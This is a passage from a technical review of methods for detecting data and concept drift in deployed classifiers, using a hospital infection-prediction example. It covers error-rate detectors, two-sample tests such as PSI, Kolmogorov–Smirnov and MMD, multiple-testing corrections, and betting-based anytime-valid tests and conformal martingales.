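| STEPD | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| HDDM_A | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| HDDM_W | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| ADWIN | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
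| CUSUM | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| DDM | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| Page–Hinkley | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

SEED and STEPD, which both compare recent error rates with older ones, did best, but they missed about 40% of abrupt shifts, and about three quarters of their alarms on the gradual streams were false. A detector can also reach high recall by raising alarms constantly. GMA, a moving-average chart, caught between 97% and 100% of shifts, but only 5% to 8% of its alarms were correct. High recall is easier to reach this way on the gradual streams, because their windows are twice as long and more random alarms fall inside them.

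Low recall has at least two plausible causes. First, detectors may have had too little time. In the two longest streams, the shift came after 50,000 to 80,000 predictions, and detectors had 2,500 more predictions in which to find it. If DDM had raised no earlier alarm, it would need about 2,900 to 3,600 predictions at its usual threshold to detect a rise in the error rate from 0.10 to 0.15. Second, the classifier recovers as it learns from the new labels, so the rise in errors may end before it triggers an alarm. The software's CUSUM uses parameters like those of Page–Hinkley, without the log-likelihood scores described earlier. The search considered only λ values of 50 or more, so such a detector never raises an alarm if the tree relearns its task after 30 extra errors.

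The choice of classifier can change a detector's results considerably. When Cerqueira and colleagues repeated the label-swap test on one dataset with five classifiers, Page–Hinkley tied for second place with an F1 of 0.78 on one boosting method, but scored no more than 0.06 with any of the other four. They still describe the ranking of detectors as largely stable.

### Conflicting results on DDM and ADWIN

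Iovine and colleagues tested ten detectors at their default settings on 16 real and synthetic streams. To make the error signal easy to interpret, they used a simple classifier that divides the inputs into a grid and predicts the most common recent label in each cell. They describe DDM and Page–Hinkley as conservative detectors that raise few false alarms but respond slowly. ADWIN detected the most shifts but was more prone to false alarms.

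Oda (2026), by contrast, found in *What Changed?* that DDM at its default settings raised an alarm on 80% of synthetic streams in which nothing changed. He tested it with a logistic model that kept learning, on streams of 20,000 items, with ten random seeds for each kind of stream. In some streams, the labelling rule changed at item 10,000, either by a modest change of threshold (SEA) or by a complete change of rule (STAGGER). In others, only the inputs shifted, or nothing changed.

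Much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from how they count false alarms. On streams that contain shifts, Iovine and colleagues calculate the share of alarms that are false, then rank the detectors. Oda calculates the share of runs with any false alarm. If a detector catches four shifts and raises one false alarm in one run, its false alarm rate is 20% by the first measure, but the run counts as a failure by the second.

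The two results can also be put on the same scale. If false alarms occur at a constant rate, an 80% chance of one within 20,000 predictions means an average of one every 12,000 or so. At 100 patients a day, that is one every four months, which some hospitals might accept. It also lies well within the range that Iovine and colleagues measured when they changed only the learner, on a stream with gradual shifts:

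| Learner | Detector | Predictions between false alarms | Mean delay | Shifts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| Hoeffding tree | DDM | 1,408 | 711 | 40% |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | DDM | 23,130 | 358 | 80% |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 4,365 | 405 | 30% |

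Across learners, DDM's average time between false alarms varied by a factor of about 170, and ADWIN's by little more than two. Calling DDM conservative or oversensitive therefore makes little sense without naming the learner. *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023) supports the view that DDM is conservative, reporting that DDM and ADWIN raised the fewest false alarms on streams without shifts.

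Oda also tried to remove false alarms by adjusting each detector's sensitivity on streams where nothing changed, then tested the chosen setting on new streams. DDM and EDDM raised false alarms at every setting he tried. Page–Hinkley stopped raising them only at a threshold where it missed every SEA shift. ADWIN missed the SEA shift in six of ten seeds (60%), both at its default setting and after this adjustment, so its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Oda was comparing these detectors with his own method, which also tries to identify the type of shift, and his streams suit that aim.

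An older study, *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2022), found no such weakness in ADWIN. On SEA and two other synthetic datasets, ADWIN detected every abrupt shift in the first affected batch, without false alarms. The classifiers in that study were trained once and never updated, so their error rates stayed high after a shift, whereas Oda's logistic model could adapt. Oda's SEA shift was also fairly small, since never retraining lowered accuracy by about five points, compared with 26 on STAGGER. By the formula above, ADWIN needs about 1,700 predictions to detect a rise in error rate from 0.08 to 0.13, and an adaptive model may have recovered by then. The older result may be the better guide for models that are never updated, as in many hospitals.

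The same study reports that DDM missed every abrupt synthetic shift, while Oda puts DDM's miss rate at 5%. Nothing in DDM's rule obviously explains why it would fail completely on a fixed classifier, so the settings or the implementation may be responsible.

It is much clearer that EDDM raises too many false alarms. It raised one in every one of Oda's runs. In the study of drift locality, it had the shortest delay and the second-highest recall, but so many false alarms that its precision rounded to 0%. Frequent false alarms are to be expected, because EDDM's limit ignores sampling noise.

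### Why benchmark scores can mislead

Real data rarely come with reliable shift dates. The Electricity dataset, from the New South Wales market, has been a standard benchmark since Gama and colleagues tested DDM on it, but they wrote that they did not know whether or when it shifted. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues relied on a later analysis that dates a shift to 2 May 1997, when wholesale trade with neighbouring regions began. They counted any earlier alarm as false, but prices also respond to weather and season, so such an alarm could reflect a real change.

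Their false-alarm rates on real data also come from very few observations. Only two full weeks of Electricity test data precede the shift. In their other real dataset, on airline delays, they treated the weekend as the shift and tested the detectors on one week, with Wednesday and Thursday as the only normal days. ADWIN had the best false-alarm rate among detectors that caught the shift, 0.5, which means it raised a false alarm on one of those two days.

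Artificial shifts have known dates, but the shuffling that Cerqueira and colleagues use also removes seasons, trends and runs of similar cases, as they acknowledge. The same detectors could raise more false alarms on data from a real hospital ward than on the shuffled data.

Neighbouring labels in the Electricity data are often the same, because the records are half an hour apart and each label shows whether the price is above or below its average over the past 24 hours. A model that has just retrained on recent records can do well by repeating the latest label, so even a false alarm can improve its accuracy. Many studies nevertheless judge a detector by the accuracy of the model that retrains on its alarms. In the original DDM experiment, retraining on DDM's alarms cut the error rate on the final day to 0.104, from 0.187 for a model trained on all the data. But a model trained on the last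 year alone, without a detector, reached 0.125. The experiment is therefore good evidence that recent data help, but much weaker evidence that DDM found real shifts.

Average delays usually leave out missed shifts. With the adaptive tree in the table above, DDM has a shorter mean delay than ADWIN (358 predictions against 405), but DDM's average covers only the 20% of shifts it caught. If each missed shift counted as a delay of 3,000 predictions, the averages would be about 2,470 for DDM and 1,180 for ADWIN. Cerqueira and colleagues also leave missed shifts out of their delay measure, and advise reading it alongside recall.

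Tuning can also make a detector look better than it is. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues used the best configuration they found for each detector, which an engineer could not identify before a shift. Default settings have a similar problem, since developers often chose them to suit the datasets in their own papers. Cerqueira and colleagues avoid this by testing on a dataset they had not used for tuning, and they attribute much of STEPD's success to the tuned settings. In the study of drift locality, STEPD was among the detectors with the most false alarms.

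In her later thesis, *Monitoring and Maintaining Machine Learning Models Against Concept Drift* (2026), Poenaru-Olaru concludes that a detector's usefulness as a signal for retraining depends on the dataset and has to be tested in each case. Hospital staff could do part of this testing before deployment by running a detector on a stretch of normal past data, adjusting it until false alarms were rare enough, and checking the setting on a later stretch. The check is essential. Oda re-implemented WATCH, the monitor by Prinster and colleagues, and adjusted it until it raised no false alarms on one set of unchanged streams, but it still raised alarms on two of five others.

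## Comparing a recent window with a reference sample

When labels arrive too late to monitor the error rate, or never arrive, hospital staff can still use a two-sample test to compare recent patients with a reference sample from a period when the classifier worked well. The test computes a distance between n recent inputs and m reference inputs. The p-value is the probability of a distance at least that large if both sets come from the same distribution. The choice of distance determines which shifts the test can detect.

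### Why pure concept shift leaves no trace in the inputs

A pure concept shift leaves P(X) unchanged, so the predictions f(X) also keep their distribution as long as the model doesn't change. Any statistic computed from unlabelled inputs and predictions therefore crosses its threshold exactly as often after the shift as before. A test at level 0.05 has power 0.05 against such a shift, and neither a better distance nor more data can raise it. In the concept-shift version of the running example, the error rate doubles while the unlabelled data keep the same distribution.

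Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, make the more general point that unlabelled data are not enough to detect a shift, measure it and correct the model without assumptions about how the joint distribution changes. In practice, concept shifts often come with changes in the inputs, as at the Boston hospital that changed its disease codes, and an input test may detect those changes.

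### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one numerical feature at a time. Let F_ref(x) be the share of reference patients whose value is at most x, and F_new(x) the same share among recent patients. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = sup over x of |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|

If a continuous feature has not shifted, the distribution of D does not depend on what the feature measures, so the same thresholds work for ages and blood counts. At the 0.05 level, the threshold is about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)). With 100 recent patients and a very large reference sample, it is about 0.136. In the covariate-shift version of the running example, the share of older patients rises from 0.25 to 0.75. The curves are then 0.50 apart at the age that divides the groups, so one day's patients are more than enough to detect the shift.

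Given enough data, the test can detect any change in a single feature's distribution, although it is weak at detecting changes in the tails, where both cumulative distribution curves are close to 0 or 1. It cannot detect a change in how features relate to each other. For example, if fever and a high white-cell count used to occur in the same patients and now occur in different ones, each feature's distribution may stay the same, so testing the features separately would miss the change.

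The test also needs values with a natural order. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give an example from credit scoring of a variable without one, which records whether customers apply in a branch, online or by phone. They also show that the test is too sensitive with very large samples. With 100,000 customers, a change in the share of men from 50% to 50.5% gives a p-value of 0.15%, though few banks would rebuild a model because of it.

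### The population stability index

Banks more often use the population stability index, or PSI. It divides a feature into B bins and compares the share of recent cases in each bin, p_j, with the reference share, q_j:

PSI = Σ (p_j − q_j) ln(p_j/q_j), summed over the bins

The population stability index (PSI) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new shares from the old plus that of the old from the new. With two age bins, the covariate shift above gives a PSI of 1.10. The index works for unordered categories, but it does not detect movement within a bin and, like the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, covers only one feature at a time.

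The usual thresholds come from a 1994 book on credit scoring by Lewis. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) reports that Lewis recommended no action below 0.10, further investigation from 0.10 to 0.25, and possibly a new model above 0.25. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, treats anything above 0.2 as a significant change. These thresholds do not adjust for sample size.

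A short calculation shows why they should. If nothing has changed, p_j is close to q_j, so ln(p_j/q_j) is approximately (p_j − q_j)/q_j and

PSI ≈ Σ (p_j − q_j)²/q_j

If the reference sample is large enough for its shares to be practically exact, this is Pearson's chi-square statistic divided by n. PSI is then approximately a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by n. With ten bins, an unchanged feature has an average PSI of 9/n, which at n = 50 is 0.18. PSI exceeds 0.2 whenever the chi-square variable exceeds 0.2n:

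| Batch size n | Average PSI without a shift | Chance of exceeding 0.2, one feature | Chance for at least one of 14 independent features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 35% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 0.09 | 1.8% | 22% |
| 150 | 0.06 | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 0.045 | under 0.001% | 0.01% |

The chi-square approximation somewhat underestimates the false alarm rate for small samples. Potgieter and colleagues simulated PSI with ten equal bins and a threshold of 0.25. When there was no shift, PSI exceeded the threshold in 23.6% of trials at n = 50 and 0.86% at n = 100, compared with 18.7% and 0.30% under the approximation.

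Potgieter and colleagues also simulated a moderate shift with a true index of 0.1. The alarm rate fell from 55% at n = 50 to 25% at n = 100 and 0.03% at n = 500. They consider this decline a weakness of the fixed threshold, but it is a weakness only if a shift of that size matters, because the true index is below 0.25 and sampling noise caused many of the alarms at n = 50.

A calibrated threshold equals the chi-square quantile divided by n, the size of the recent window. For ten bins at the 0.05 level, the quantile is 16.9, so the threshold is 0.34 at n = 50 but 0.017 at n = 1,000. When the reference sample is also small, its sampling error matters too. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) accounts for this by replacing n with nm/(n + m), where m is the size of the reference sample. According to the paper, omitting this adjustment when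 both samples are the same size raises the false-alarm probability from 5% to about 31.5% with five bins.

PSI becomes infinite if a bin is empty in only one of the samples. Users sometimes merge bins or drop the infinite term. Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, which compares each sample with the average of the two and stays finite. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a simulation for setting PSI thresholds without the chi-square approximation. The user draws many samples of size n from the reference shares, computes the PSI for each, and sets the threshold at the value that 5% of the results exceed.

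### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, the distance behind kernel CUSUM, compares all features together. If X and X′ are independent draws from the recent distribution and Y and Y′ from the reference distribution, then

MMD² = E[k(X,X′)] + E[k(Y,Y′)] − 2E[k(X,Y)]

The kernel k is usually Gaussian, so similarity decreases with the distance between two records. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) describes the common practice of setting the kernel's width to the median distance between all pairs of records. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Given enough data, the test can therefore detect any change in P(X), including the change in how fever and white-cell counts occur together.

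The threshold usually comes from a permutation test. The user pools both samples, then randomly splits the pool in two and recomputes MMD, typically hundreds of times. The p-value is the share of splits, including the original one, whose MMD is at least as large as the one observed. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) notes that this procedure keeps the false-alarm probability of a single test at its stated level for any sample size, provided the pooled data are exchangeable. With 100 random splits, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, so a level much stricter than 0.01 needs more splits.

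A test that can detect any change given unlimited data may still miss one in a batch of 200 records. A shift in one feature may be small compared with ordinary variation in the others, and a feature with a large numerical range can dominate the distances. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016) recommends choosing the kernel to maximise power, using separate data so that the final test stays valid. Computing time is also a constraint, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) offers a version that runs hundreds of times faster but loses about a √2 factor in power.

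### Training a classifier to separate old from new

In a classifier two-sample test, staff label reference cases 0 and recent cases 1, train a second classifier on half of the data to tell them apart, and test it on the rest. If both samples come from the same distribution and are the same size, this classifier should be right about half the time. With 100 held-out cases, its chance of getting 59 or more right is then 0.044, so 59 right answers are enough for an alarm at the 0.05 level. The test's power is 0.62 if the classifier's true accuracy is 0.60, but only 0.24 if it is 0.55.

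Such a test can detect any difference that the second classifier can learn, including changed relations between features. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) explains the main trade-off, which is that a flexible classifier finds subtler differences but needs more training data, leaving fewer cases for the test. Counting right answers also discards information, because 40 held-out cases allow only 41 possible accuracies. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) attributes a loss of power to this coarseness. However, staff can use the cases that the classifier most confidently identifies as recent as examples of what has changed.

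### Testing the model's own outputs

The hospital's classifier already condenses each patient's record into a prediction. Black-box shift detection compares the distribution of these predictions with the distribution in the reference sample. Under label shift, the classifier treats patients with a given true label as it did before, so

P_new(ŷ) = Σ P(ŷ|y) P_new(y), summed over the labels y

In the label-shift version of the running example, the share of flagged patients rises from 0.18 to 0.44. On a normal day, staff would expect 18 flagged patients in 100, with a standard deviation of 3.8. A day with 44 would be an unmistakable sign of a shift, even if the test results take a month to arrive.

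Lipton and colleagues prove that, under label shift, the distribution of predictions stays the same only if the distribution of labels does. The result requires the confusion matrix, the table of how often each prediction occurs with each true label, to be invertible. With two classes, it is invertible if the classifier flags infected patients at a different rate from uninfected ones. Solving the equation that relates the two distributions gives an estimate of P_new(y), the new label proportions.

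The proof does not extend to covariate shift. Suppose that, in the covariate example, infection is equally common in both age groups, and missed infections and false flags are equal in number within each group. When the age mix shifts, the share of flagged patients stays the same even though the error rate doubles. A test on age would raise an alarm the same day.

### Dimension reduction and an early benchmark

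Distances between raw images, which may have thousands of pixels, are a poor basis for a test, so designers often reduce each input to a few numbers first. Principal component analysis keeps the directions of greatest variation, an autoencoder compresses the input with a neural network, and black-box shift detection uses the model's outputs. Any reduction can hide a shift, because many different inputs reduce to the same numbers.

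Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared such combinations on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They created shifts by adding noise, rotating or enlarging images, removing examples of one class, and applying adversarial changes. They ran the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each dimension separately and corrected for the number of tests. The table gives the share of shifts that each method detected at the 0.05 level.

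| What the test compares | Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's class probabilities | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Raw pixels | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Code from an untrained autoencoder | MMD | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 0.28 | 0.55 | not run |
| Old and new images | Classifier | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

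The class probabilities did best overall, even for many shifts that violate the label-shift assumption. Engineers could therefore use a model they had already trained as part of the detector. However, detection rates varied widely between shifts. Even with 10,000 images, the best method detected weak noise in only 10% of trials.

Rabanser and colleagues also found a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, which should have the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but they found no harm to the model's accuracy, so a very small p-value is not evidence that a shift matters.

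### Choosing the window and the reference

A longer window makes small shifts easier to detect but takes longer to fill with new data. Suppose the share of older patients rises from 0.25 to 0.35, and the staff test this share at the 0.05 level against a large reference sample. With a one-day window of 100 patients, the test has a power of about 0.62. With a four-day window, the power reaches 0.99 once all the patients in the window come from after the shift. On the first day after the shift, though, three quarters of the patients in the four-day window come from before it, and the chance of an alarm is only about 0.22.

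The size of the reference sample also limits how much information the comparison can provide. By Ba's formula, 500 reference cases and 100 recent ones carry as much information as 83 recent cases and an unlimited reference. This effective number can't exceed 500, however many recent cases are added. If the reference moves with the stream, as a sample of last month's patients would, a slow shift can change both samples together, making the shift harder to detect. Comparing against a fixed reference avoids this problem but also picks up harmless seasonal changes.

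In very long windows, even trivial differences become statistically significant. Potgieter and colleagues therefore test whether the share of cases in any bin has moved by more than a chosen tolerance. With ten equal bins and 1,000 cases, a tolerance of two percentage points raises the 5% threshold for Pearson's statistic, divided by the number of cases, from 0.017 to about 0.07. Choosing the tolerance still requires a judgement about harm, because a two-point movement may affect the model's loss greatly or not at all.

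### Correcting for many features

The Bonferroni correction limits the false alarms that come from testing many features at once. It divides the significance level by the number of tests, so 14 features would each be tested at 0.05/14 = 0.0036. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, whether or not the features are related, but makes each test moderately less sensitive. For 100 patients and a large reference, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold rises from 0.136 to 0.178, so detecting the same gap takes about 1.7 times as many patients.

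Ba proposes the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for monitoring many features. The procedure sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/K, and flags the k features with the smallest p-values. If the tests are independent, the expected share of false discoveries among the flagged features is at most α. This suits a search for which features changed, since an analyst can tolerate a few false discoveries. When no feature has changed, the chance of flagging anything is also at most α.

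Both corrections cover only one round of tests, so false alarms still accumulate if the staff repeat the tests every day. A joint test such as MMD also needs a correction for repetition, though not for the number of features.

### Five detectors over thirty quiet days

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often common detectors raise false alarms in daily use. He used the Adult Income dataset, which has about 30,000 census records with 14 features. For 30 days, he drew each day's batch at random from the same data as the reference, so every alarm was false. In a second experiment, with daily batches of 200, he gradually raised the ages in the data over ten days. The table shows averages over five runs. Least-squares density difference (LSDD) directly estimates the squared difference between two distributions.

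| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 | Drift days with an alarm, 5-year rise | 20-year rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, threshold 0.2 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |

If a high PSI on any feature counts as an alarm, the chi-square approximation explains the result at n = 50 but not at n = 100, where it predicts about 7 alarm days and Singh counted 29. Twenty-nine alarm days would require a false-alarm rate of about 22% per feature, twelve times the calculated 1.8%. At n = 150, the approximation predicts 0.2 alarm days, compared with 12.2 observed.

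The small-sample error that Potgieter and colleagues found is too small to account for this. Rare categories that leave bins empty may have contributed. The reference sample may also have been as small as the batch, which would raise the rate at n = 100 to 35% per feature. But that would also produce about 7 alarm days at n = 200, and Singh counted 1.6. His advice to avoid PSI below about 200 records fits his setup, but the safe size elsewhere depends on the bins, the reference sample and the number of features.

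Singh also writes that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms with some loss of sensitivity, but his tables don't support this. For Kolmogorov–Smirnov, LSDD and MMD, the standard and corrected counts are identical at all ten batch sizes, and the table of detection rates has no corrected results. He also gives the corrected level as about 0.007, but 0.05/14 is 0.0036.

The standard counts look too low for uncorrected tests. Over 30 days, fourteen independent Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests at 0.05 would raise alarms by chance on about 15 days, and a single MMD test would do so on about 1.5 days. Singh's counts average about 0.2 for both methods across all batch sizes. Most likely, his software applied a stricter threshold in both sets of results, so the low counts are not evidence that uncorrected tests are safe.

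A stricter threshold may partly explain why MMD missed every shift, since a test at the 0.05 level would have raised about ten alarms in those 200 batches by chance. Singh blames the default kernel. The scale of the features could also matter, because one of the 14 is a census weight with values typically above 100,000. Singh lists label encoding and the removal of missing values among his preparation steps, but not rescaling. Without rescaling, this weight would dominate the distance between any two records, and a 20-year difference in age would barely affect it.

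## Tests that remain valid under continuous checking

Staff who repeat a two-sample test every day will sooner or later get a false alarm, even if each test is valid on its own. An anytime-valid test limits the probability of any false alarm over the whole stream, so staff can check the result after every patient and stop whenever they like. Most such tests are based on betting. If nothing has changed, no betting strategy makes money on average, so large winnings are evidence of a change.

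### Testing by betting

The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. Before each prediction, the gambler chooses a betting function b_t, which sets the factor that will multiply the wealth for each possible outcome. The factors can't be negative, and when nothing has changed, their expected value given the past must be at most 1:

M_t = M_(t−1) · b_t(u_t), with E[b_t(u_t) | u₁, …, u_(t−1)] ≤ 1

The wealth M_t is then a supermartingale, a process whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. If the expected factor is exactly 1, the wealth is a martingale.

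In the running example, u_t is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. At the normal error rate of 0.10, the fair odds on an error are 9 to 1. Suppose the gambler always stakes a ninth of the current wealth on an error. An error then doubles the wealth, and a correct prediction multiplies it by 8/9, or 0.889. These multipliers are the likelihood ratios from CUSUM, so the logarithm of the wealth is the running sum in Wald's test. They average 1 on normal data, which makes the bet fair. The bet remains valid as long as the probability of an error on the next patient, given all earlier outcomes, is at most 0.10, so the errors don't have to be independent.

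Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a gambler is unlikely ever to become rich:

P(M_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

If the gambler stops on reaching 20, the expected wealth is still at most 1, because stopping is itself a betting strategy. If the chance of reaching 20 were more than 1 in 20, the expected wealth would exceed 1, so an alarm at a wealth of 20 has a false-alarm probability of at most 0.05 over an unlimited stream. In the running example, this probability is between 0.025 and 0.05, because the wealth passes 20 by doubling and is therefore below 40 when the gambler stops.

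Once the error rate is 0.20, the logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.0444 per prediction on average. If the shift is present when the betting begins, the logarithm takes about 67 predictions to reach the required log 20, or 3.00, which is less than a day's patients. If the staff don't know the new error rate in advance, the gambler can divide the wealth among several bets or adjust the stake to past outcomes, and Ville's inequality still holds.

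### E-processes and confidence sequences

Hospital staff may not know the normal error rate exactly. An e-process extends the betting argument to a set of distributions that all count as normal. It is a nonnegative process whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the set, no matter when the user decides to stop. Ville's inequality applies to e-processes too. Every nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 is an e-process, but Bhattacharyya and Ramdas note that the converse is false.

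For example, suppose "normal" means only that errors are independent and occur at some constant rate. Imagine one gambler for each possible rate, whose bets are fair if that rate is the true one. The smallest wealth among the gamblers is an e-process, because it can't exceed the wealth of the gambler with the true rate.

The same gamblers provide a confidence sequence, a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … that all contain the true value θ with a stated probability:

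P(θ ∈ C_t for every t) ≥ 1 − α

At each moment, the interval contains the error rates whose gamblers' wealth has not reached 1/α. Suppose the classifier has made 100 errors in 1,000 predictions, and each gambler spreads the initial wealth evenly over all alternative rates from 0 to 1. The 95% confidence sequence then runs from 0.069 to 0.138, while the ordinary 95% interval runs from 0.081 to 0.119. The confidence sequence is wider because it has to stay valid when it is recomputed after every patient. Recomputing the ordinary bound that often made it fail in the simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas described earlier.

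### Late shifts and restarts

The delay of 67 predictions applies when the betting begins at the moment of the shift. On normal data, the logarithm of the wealth falls by 0.0367 per prediction, as Wald's sum does. If the gambler begins 1,000 predictions before the shift, the wealth has typically dropped to about 10⁻¹⁶ when the shift arrives. Winning back the loss adds about 830 predictions to the delay, for a total of nearly 900.

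A smaller stake reduces this problem without solving it. A bet designed for an error rate of 0.15 loses 0.0109 per normal prediction. Detection then takes 85 predictions if the shift comes immediately and about 390 if it comes after 1,000 normal predictions. The delay still grows linearly with the length of the normal period.

The remedy is to start a new gambler at every prediction, so that one of them always begins just as the shift arrives. These gamblers can share a single unit of wealth. The gambler who starts at prediction k receives a share w_k and holds it as cash until then. If the shares add up to 1, the total is still a fair gambler's wealth, and an alarm at 1/α keeps the false-alarm probability at or below α. The gambler who starts at the right moment has only w_k to begin with, so the sum must grow by an additional log(1/w_k). Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use shares that shrink slowly:

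w_k = 1/log(e + k − 1) − 1/log(e + k)

Alternatively, each gambler can receive a full unit. New money then enters at every step, and the total is no longer a supermartingale. Instead it is an e-detector, which Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, define as a nonnegative process M that satisfies

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping time τ and every normal distribution. If the alarm comes when M reaches γ, then E[M_τ] is at least γ, and so is the expected time to a false alarm. An e-detector thus controls the average run length.

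The table applies these options to the running example. The delays use average growth rates and count only the right gambler, ignoring those with neighbouring starts.

| Normal predictions before the shift | One gambler, alarm at 20 | Shared unit, alarm at 20 | A unit for every start, alarm at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 100 | 207 |
| 1,000 | 890 | 310 | 207 |
| 100,000 | 82,700 | 437 | 207 |

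The delay in the last column stays the same, but the e-detector that sums all the gamblers' wealth would raise between five and ten false alarms over 100,000 normal predictions.

Shin and colleagues give two recursions for e-detectors. One adds up the gamblers' wealth and the other takes the largest:

R_t = b_t · (R_(t−1) + 1) and C_t = b_t · max(C_(t−1), 1)

When the betting factors b_t are likelihood ratios, these are Shiryaev–Roberts and CUSUM. More generally, b_t can be any bet that is fair or unfavourable on normal data, so the method also works when no likelihood is available.

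Shin and colleagues demonstrate this with the Cleveland Cavaliers' point margins over eight basketball seasons. They count an average margin of −1 or less as normal, look for a rise above +1, and assume only that no margin exceeds 80 points. One valid bet multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(x + 1) after a game with margin x, where λ is between 0 and 1/79. Their own bets also adapt to the variance. With the average run length set to at least 1,000 games, the alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. This is a single case chosen with hindsight, but it shows that the threshold can be set without simulation or past data.

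### Building a conformal test martingale

The bets described so far require an assumption about normal conditions, such as an error rate of 0.10 or less, whereas a conformal test martingale requires only that normal data be exchangeable. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced the method in 2003.

The user first chooses a nonconformity score s, a number that is larger for stranger cases. It could be the classifier's uncertainty about a patient or, if labels are available, its loss. A poor choice of score makes the test weaker but not invalid.

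The next step turns each score into a p-value by ranking it among all scores so far, including itself:

p_t = (number of scores above s_t + v_t × number equal to s_t) / t

Here v_t is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the data are exchangeable, the newest score is equally likely to take any rank, whatever the order of the earlier ones. The p-values are therefore independent and uniform between 0 and 1, no matter how the scores are distributed. This argument can fail on dependent data because conformal martingales assume exchangeable scores, as *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) points out.

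The gambler then bets that p-values will be smaller than they should be. Any nonnegative function f whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is at most 1 is a valid bet. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the example

f(p) = (1 − cp) / (1 − c/2)

With c = 0.5, a patient with the fifth-highest of 100 scores has a p-value of about 0.05, which multiplies the wealth by 1.30. A score in the middle leaves the wealth unchanged, and the lowest score multiplies it by about 0.67.

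The wealth is the product f(p₁) × f(p₂) × … × f(p_t), and the test raises an alarm when it reaches 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the false-alarm probability is at most α for any distribution of the data. Prinster and colleagues weight the ranks so that such a martingale can adapt to mild covariate shifts.

### How new data hide the shift

After a shift, each new score joins the sample used to evaluate the next one. Unusual scores become common in that sample, so later unusual scores no longer have small p-values, an effect statisticians call contamination.

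The running example shows how much contamination weakens the evidence. The score is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and the bet pays 2 for a p-value up to 0.10 and 0.889 for anything larger. An error's p-value is uniform between 0 and the share of errors so far. When the shift begins after 1,000 normal predictions, that share is 0.10, so every error pays 2, as in the original bet. After another 605 predictions, the share has risen to 0.138, and an error pays 2 only 73% of the time. At that point the wealth stops growing on average and begins to fall.

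A gambler who starts at the shift still reaches 20 after about 77 predictions, but the logarithm of the wealth never rises by more than about 10 in total. For a gambler who started at deployment, it has already fallen by 36.7, so that gambler can be expected never to raise an alarm. The gamblers who share one unit need a rise of 13.8, which is also more than is possible. With 10,000 normal predictions before the shift, the possible rise is ten times as large, and the shared-wealth method detects the shift after about 400 predictions, close to the 375 it would need without contamination.

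A conformal test martingale cannot detect a shift that comes before the stream begins, because all the data in the stream come from the same new distribution. In 50 runs with a harmful label shift at the start of deployment, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that the martingales did not grow. When the shift came soon after deployment, only a small fraction of the martingales detected it, although it reduced accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

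### Keeping the reference fixed

An obvious solution is to rank every new score in the same reference sample, taken before deployment. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, give the usual formula for n reference scores:

p = (1 + number of reference scores at or above the new score) / (n + 1)

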